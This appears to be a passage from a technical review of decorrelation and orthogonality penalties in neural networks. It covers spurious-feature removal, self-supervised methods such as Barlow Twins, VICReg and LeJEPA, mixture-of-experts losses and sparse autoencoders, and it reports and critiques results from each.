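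Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They explain that spurious features are partly informative and correlated with each other, so training shifts the model's reliance to the ones that remain. In a survey of 30 published methods for reducing such biases, they found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this shift. They recommend measuring several biases after training a language model on the corrected reward, because tests of the reward model on fixed data can miss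 the shift.

A network can also learn, without attribute labels, which directions to remove. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, did this to detect manipulated faces with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. They found that 32 directions accounted for more than 75% of the variance in CLIP's features, and they attributed this variance mostly to factors such as identity and background. Their method, SeLop, learns 32 orthonormal directions in each of the last 12 layers and removes them from the features of the image patches. It trains only these directions and the final classifier, using the ordinary classification loss.

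SeLop's detectors worked much better than plain CLIP on new datasets. AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real image, rose from 0.763 to 0.901 on Celeb-DF-v2 and from 0.742 to 0.853 on DFDC, where guessing would give 0.5. The advantage over other ways of adapting CLIP was much smaller. Over five datasets, SeLop averaged 0.902 and the next best method 0.896. Removing too many directions made the detector worse, and AUC on DFDC fell to 0.713 when 36 were removed in each of 16 layers.

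Wang and colleagues argue that the classification loss makes SeLop remove spurious directions and keep the real signs of forgery. The loss does discourage removing real signs, because the classifier needs them, but it equally discourages removing a spurious feature that predicts the training labels. Since SeLop removes a fixed number of directions, the loss favours removing those least useful for predicting the training labels, which are more likely to be irrelevant than spurious. Removing irrelevant variation could still help on new datasets.

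To check what SeLop had removed, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the removed directions alone. Its AUC on the new datasets was between 0.54 and 0.66, so these directions contained few signs of forgery that carry over to other data. This fits both explanations, since neither irrelevant nor spurious features would work well on new datasets. Testing the same classifier on images from the training distribution could separate the two, since only spurious features would predict the labels well there.

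## Decorrelation in self-supervised and language models

In supervised training, the labels stop a network from producing useless features, so a decorrelation penalty is optional. Self-supervised networks train without labels, and many could meet their main objective by producing the same output for every input. A decorrelation penalty helps prevent this. Removing the decorrelation term from two well-known methods lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11 and 14 percentage points, far more than such penalties usually gain in supervised networks. The evidence on language models is more limited, and some of it conflicts.

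### Two kinds of collapse

Many self-supervised image methods make two views of a picture by cropping it at random and distorting its colours, then train a network to give both views the same features. The features should then depend on what the picture shows rather than on the distortion. Researchers usually test the features with a linear probe.

A network that outputs the same numbers for every picture gives both views identical features, so it meets this objective perfectly. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the features differ between pictures but vary along only a few dimensions, for example because all 2,048 outputs are copies of one feature. A classifier can't collapse this far without a high task loss, because it needs enough dimensions to separate its classes.

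A covariance penalty discourages dimensional collapse, but it doesn't prevent complete collapse on its own, because constant features have zero covariance. Something else has to keep the features varying.

### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, named their method after Horace Barlow, whose 1961 proposal about redundancy in the senses inspired it. An encoder turns each view into 2,048 features, and a small extra network, the projector, turns those into 8,192 outputs. For a batch of pictures, $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between output $i$ on one view and output $j$ on the other. The loss pushes this cross-correlation matrix towards the identity:

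$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

The diagonal term penalises each output for responding differently to the two views. Correlation ignores scale, so this term depends on how much of the output's variation comes from the picture rather than the distortion. The off-diagonal term penalises outputs that carry the same information. The best $\lambda$ was 0.005, but the off-diagonal term can still be large because it sums over 67 million entries, compared with 8,192 for the diagonal term. If all the outputs were copies of one perfectly stable feature, the diagonal term would be zero and the off-diagonal term, after multiplying by $\lambda$, would be about 335,500.

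Zbontar and colleagues removed parts of the loss and measured the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet after 300 epochs:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 71.4% |
| Diagonal term only | 57.3% |
| Off-diagonal term only | 0.1% |

With 1,000 classes, an accuracy of 0.1% is chance level. The off-diagonal term does not make the features agree between views, so the outputs can be uncorrelated but useless. The diagonal term alone prevents complete collapse, because a constant output has no correlation with anything, but it allows features to duplicate each other. Zbontar and colleagues also tested a version without batch normalisation in the projector, where replacing correlations with covariances reduced accuracy from 71.2% to 53.4%.

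The loss never comes close to its ideal value. A batch of 2,048 images gives a matrix of rank at most 2,047, so it cannot equal an identity matrix with 8,192 rows. Even with perfect agreement between views, the off-diagonal term can't fall below about 123. This seems to do little harm, since accuracy kept rising as Zbontar and colleagues added projector outputs. Accuracy also hardly changed when they cut the batch to 256, whereas SimCLR, which pushes apart the features of different images, lost about four points.

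The linear probe reads the encoder's features, not the projector's outputs, so the loss never directly penalises correlations between the features that people use.

### VICReg

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, gave each requirement its own term. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ contain the projector's outputs for the two views of $n$ pictures, with $d$ outputs per view. The loss is

$$L_{\text{VICReg}}=25\,s(Z,Z')+25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+c(Z)+c(Z')$$

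$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i-z_i'\|^2,\qquad v=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\max\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{\text{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right),\qquad c=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C$ is the ordinary covariance matrix of one view, so $c$ is the DeCov penalty up to a constant factor. The invariance term $s$ penalizes differences between the two views' embeddings. The variance term $v$ penalizes small standard deviations, and Zhu and colleagues later used the same penalty in supervised networks.

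Two outputs are enough to show which term prevents which failure. If we ignore $\epsilon$ and give every output that varies a variance of 1, the terms for one view are:

| Behaviour of the two outputs | Invariance | Variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stable between views, but copies of each other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncorrelated, but respond only to the distortion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
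| Uncorrelated and stable between views | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiments fit this table. After 100 epochs, the probe accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Collapse |
| Invariance and covariance | Collapse |
| Variance and covariance | Collapse |
| Invariance and variance | 57.5% |
| All three, with weights of 25, 25 and 1 | 68.6% |
| All three, with equal weights | Collapse |

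The covariance term added 11.1 points, but only once the variance term had prevented complete collapse. When all three terms had equal weights, the network still collapsed, probably because the covariance term, like DeCov, pushes features to shrink and a weak variance term cannot counter this.

Bardes and colleagues penalise the standard deviation instead of the variance because its gradient does not vanish near collapse. When an output's standard deviation is 0.05, the gradient of its variance is a twentieth of what it is at a standard deviation of 1, while the gradient of its standard deviation has hardly changed. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) points out that *VICReg* argues for this choice from the formula alone, since its ablations vary the weights of the terms but not the form of the variance term. The 2026 paper also cites a proof by Chapman and colleagues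 that VICReg does not, in general, recover full-rank features.

A covariance penalty isn't the only way to avoid redundant features. BYOL and SimSiam train one copy of the network to predict the other copy's output, and block gradients through the copy that supplies the target. Bardes and colleagues added their penalties to both:

| Method | No penalty | Variance | Variance and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
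| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| SimSiam | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| SimSiam without predictor or batch normalisation | Collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |

The covariance penalty slightly lowered accuracy in the complete methods, but raised it by 9.3 points when the predictor and batch normalisation were removed. Bardes and colleagues found that BYOL and SimSiam already produce much less correlated features than VICReg does without its covariance term. The penalty therefore helps a lot only when no other part of the method reduces redundancy.

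After 1,000 epochs with a ResNet-50, the two methods with explicit decorrelation, Barlow Twins and VICReg, both reached 73.2%. By comparison, SimCLR reached 69.3%, BYOL 74.3%, SwAV (a clustering method) 75.3% and supervised training 76.5%.

### From covariance to a full distribution

LeJEPA replaces the variance and covariance terms with SIGReg, the penalty that compares a batch of features $z_1,\dots,z_N$ with a standard Gaussian along random directions. For each random unit vector $a$, it computes

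$$T(a)=N\int\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^Ne^{it\,a^\top z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2w(t)\,dt$$

and averages the results. The sum inside is the empirical characteristic function, which describes the full distribution of the projected values, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the same function for a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ reduces the influence of large $t$.

One reason for the change is that covariances miss nonlinear redundancy. Suppose feature $u$ is a standard Gaussian and feature $v$ equals $u$ or $-u$ with equal probability. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance terms, even though $u$ determines the absolute value of $v$. SIGReg can detect this redundancy because the projection along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is exactly zero half the time, which would not happen with a Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun prove that matching any fixed number of moments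 (means, variances and so on) cannot rule out all such cases. They also show that SIGReg with enough directions is equivalent to VICReg if it checks only the mean and standard deviation along each direction.

They also argue that equal feature variances are best for linear probes when the later task is unknown. For a probe fitted by least squares without weight decay, they prove that unequal variances raise the total variance of the probe's weights. With feature variances of 1.8 and 0.2, this total is proportional to $1/1.8+1/0.2\approx5.6$, compared with 2 when both variances are 1. This increase doesn't make the predictions worse, because least squares without weight decay gives the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the features. For a probe with weight decay, they prove that unequal variances always give a larger bias on some task, but they could give a smaller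 bias on a task that depends mainly on the high-variance directions.

The third reason is that SIGReg's computation grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its square. But it also grows with the number of directions, and Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) found in *VISReg* that the best accuracy required more directions than features. The computation then grows with the square of the number of features again, although several GPUs can share the directions.

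Balestriero and LeCun report a probe accuracy of 79% on ImageNet with a ViT-H/14, a vision transformer. That network is far larger than the ResNet-50 used for the 73.2% figures, so the difference in accuracy doesn't isolate SIGReg's effect. LeJEPA's clearer benefit is simplicity, since it has one main weight to tune and needs no predictor or teacher network. About 50 architectures all learned useful features with it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

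### Results from 2026

SIGReg is weak near complete collapse, where its gradient is most needed. If all the features are zero, moving one of them slightly has no first-order effect on $T(a)$, so the gradient vanishes. Wu, Balestriero and Levine therefore bring back a separate term for scale, $(1-\sigma_j)^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of output $j$. For shape, they divide the outputs by their standard deviations, sort the projected values along each random direction, and compare them with the values expected from a Gaussian.

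SIGReg can also miss dimensional collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, took batches of 256 examples with 64 features, confined them to fewer dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed the test at a 5% significance level, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Using more random directions didn't help detect the collapse, but using batches of 1,024 did. When the features fill only 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance along a random direction itself has a variance of about 0.010 across directions. Sampling noise adds 0.008 with 256 examples, but only 0.002 with 1,024.

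A covariance penalty such as DeCov would do better on this test. If 64 features each have variance 1 on a batch that spans 48 dimensions, DeCov is at least 10.7. For 64 independent features, it averages 7.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. In small batches, SIGReg is therefore less sensitive to linear redundancy than a covariance penalty, but it can also detect nonlinear redundancy.

Das and Chaudhari's replacement, PolarReg, sets separate targets for the lengths of the feature vectors and for the angles between the vectors of different pictures. It drops the requirement that length and direction be independent, as they are in a Gaussian with equal variances, because ambiguous pictures tend to get shorter vectors. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, a preliminary version reached 79.98% with a penalty that enforced independence and 81.00% without it. SIGReg reached 78.92%, and the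 final version of PolarReg reached 82.42%.

The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the features meet both of PolarReg's targets exactly, every eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix without subtracting the means) lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1. With 256 features, the eigenvalues lie between 0.875 and 1.125. PolarReg therefore aims to spread the features almost evenly across all directions, and the improvement doesn't show that redundant features are better.

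These are some of the probe accuracies they report on ImageNet:

| Method | Network | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ViT-L/14 | 100 | 75.6% |
| VISReg | ViT-L/14 | 100 | 75.6% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L/14 | 100 | 77.2% |
| VISReg | ViT-L/14 | 400 | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L/14 | 400 | 78.8% |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | ViT-B/16 | 400 | 79.8% |

DINO and iBOT prevent collapse with a slowly changing teacher network instead of a penalty on the feature distribution. iBOT had the highest accuracy here despite using a smaller network, so methods with explicit penalties still trail on this measure. Wu, Balestriero and Levine acknowledge a similar gap on ImageNet but report better results than DINO on data unlike the training set.

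Two other papers suggest that the choice of penalty matters less than the method it is used in. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added SIGReg to I-JEPA, an older method with a teacher network, and the effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions in use) rose from 107 to 186. The paper's own change to the network did better than SIGReg, and VICReg's terms made training unstable in both runs. *IConE* (2026) stores a learned vector for every training image and regularises the whole table of vectors instead of one batch at a time. The paper tested variance and covariance terms, SIGReg and an orthogonality penalty on medical images, and attributes most of the method's success to this design rather than to the choice of penalty.

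### Decorrelated or even features in language models

Language models learn by predicting text, so a constant output would fail at once. Any benefit from decorrelation has to come from somewhere else.

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan and colleagues (2024) wanted each unit to respond to a single concept, and used low correlation between features as a stand-in. They added a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one relatively more likely. On three datasets, the penalty made activations more diverse, increased the reward margin and improved alignment performance.

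The reward margin measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answers, which is what DPO trains it to do, so a larger margin is not independent evidence of a better model. Low correlation is also a poor guide to whether units have single meanings. If $u$ and $v$ represent separate concepts and are uncorrelated with equal variance, then $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ are too, although each mixes both concepts. The penalty may have helped preference training, but not necessarily by giving units clearer meanings.

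Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found that making features less isotropic during fine-tuning improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tried, although earlier work had treated isotropy as desirable. Features are isotropic when they have equal variance in every direction. The paper measures this with IsoScore*, which uses standard methods of covariance estimation to stay reliable on small batches. IsoScore* is added to the task loss, with a positive weight to reduce isotropy or a negative weight to increase it.

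The two findings are compatible, since features can be uncorrelated even when their variances are as uneven as 1.8 and 0.2. A narrow task may also benefit from uneven features. A model that only has to separate two classes needs one direction, and spreading variance evenly over the others could preserve detail that the task doesn't use. That detail is more likely to be useful in a self-supervised encoder, which has to serve many later tasks.

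### Keeping experts distinct

In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router chooses which subnetworks, or experts, process each token. Training usually includes a load-balancing loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that this gives experts similar tokens and makes them alike. Their orthogonality loss acts on the outputs of the experts chosen for the same token. If $x_j$ and $x_k$ are two such outputs, it adds the squared length of the projection of one onto the other:

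$$\left\|\frac{\langle x_j,x_k\rangle}{\langle x_k,x_k\rangle+\epsilon}\,x_k\right\|^2\approx\|x_j\|^2\cos^2\theta_{jk}$$

They also add a loss that makes the router's scores more varied. They fine-tuned three open models with about 16 billion parameters each, separately for each of 11 benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Load-balancing loss | Best other baseline | With both new losses |
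|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 15.70% | 30.10% | 35.00% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 44.79% | 47.78% | 50.94% |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 82.32% | 84.62% | 87.62% |

The combined method did best in 29 of 33 comparisons and reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45%. Each new loss also improved accuracy without the other, which is some evidence that the orthogonality loss itself helps. But removing the load-balancing loss without adding either new loss also beat the standard baseline, so part of the gain may come from avoiding harm from load balancing during fine-tuning.

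The right-hand side of the formula also shows that halving an expert's output cuts its penalty to a quarter at the same angle, which is the same shrinking problem that DeCov has. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that an earlier orthogonality loss on expert outputs reaches its minimum when the outputs are zero, and scales each expert's outputs to a fixed size before comparing them. *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) uses squared cosines, which also do not depend on length.

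However, *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) argues that experts with orthogonal outputs need not be specialised, because orthogonality ignores length and so does not constrain how strongly each expert responds to a token. In its pretraining tests, making the router's vectors for different experts orthogonal brought only limited gains. *Function Over Form* (2026) penalises experts for receiving the same tokens and uses no geometric penalty.

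Penalising the experts' weights instead of their outputs has worked less well. Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, flattened each expert's weight matrix into one long vector and penalised the squared cosines between these vectors. The model had about 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token. The perplexities, where lower is better, were:

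| Dataset | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 5.94 ± 0.08 | 6.00 ± 0.32 |
| WikiText-103 | 3.76 ± 0.02 | 3.73 ± 0.05 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.17 ± 0.95 | 5.74 ± 1.11 |

None of these differences is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The average squared cosine between active experts' outputs stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 at every strength Kim reports. Orthogonal flattened matrices give no guarantee about outputs. For example, the matrices

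$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

are orthogonal when flattened, but both map the input $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$.

Kim's result is not a strong test of whether distinct experts help, because the penalty never made the experts more distinct. The overlap between weights was only 0.0005 without the penalty and rose to 0.0028 at the highest strength. Kim doesn't fully explain why the overlap rose under a penalty meant to reduce it. At the strength used for the perplexities, the penalty was also less than a ten-thousandth of the language-modelling loss, so it could hardly have had much direct effect.

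### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers interpret language models with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector represents one concept. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) argues that these vectors should be nearly orthogonal, because a dense activation has infinitely many decompositions and the autoencoder may otherwise not recover the true features.

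*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared inner products between dictionary vectors to the reconstruction error. The aim is to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others. But the dictionary has many more vectors than the activation has dimensions, and Livezey and colleagues showed that the squared penalty may not rule out exact duplicates in this case. Keeping the vectors apart then depends on the reconstruction error.

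*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies a different penalty to the top level of a two-level dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. The penalty pushes each feature's encoder vector towards a right angle with the decoder vectors of all the other features, to discourage duplicates such as several features for "dog". It greatly reduced the number of dead features, which the autoencoder never uses, but this doesn't show that the remaining features are easier to interpret.

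Orthogonality between all features may also be the wrong goal, because related concepts can have similar directions. The method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. This makes each step's remainder orthogonal to the feature just chosen, but still allows similar features in the dictionary. A penalty on every pair would push apart the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" even if the language model represents them as similar.
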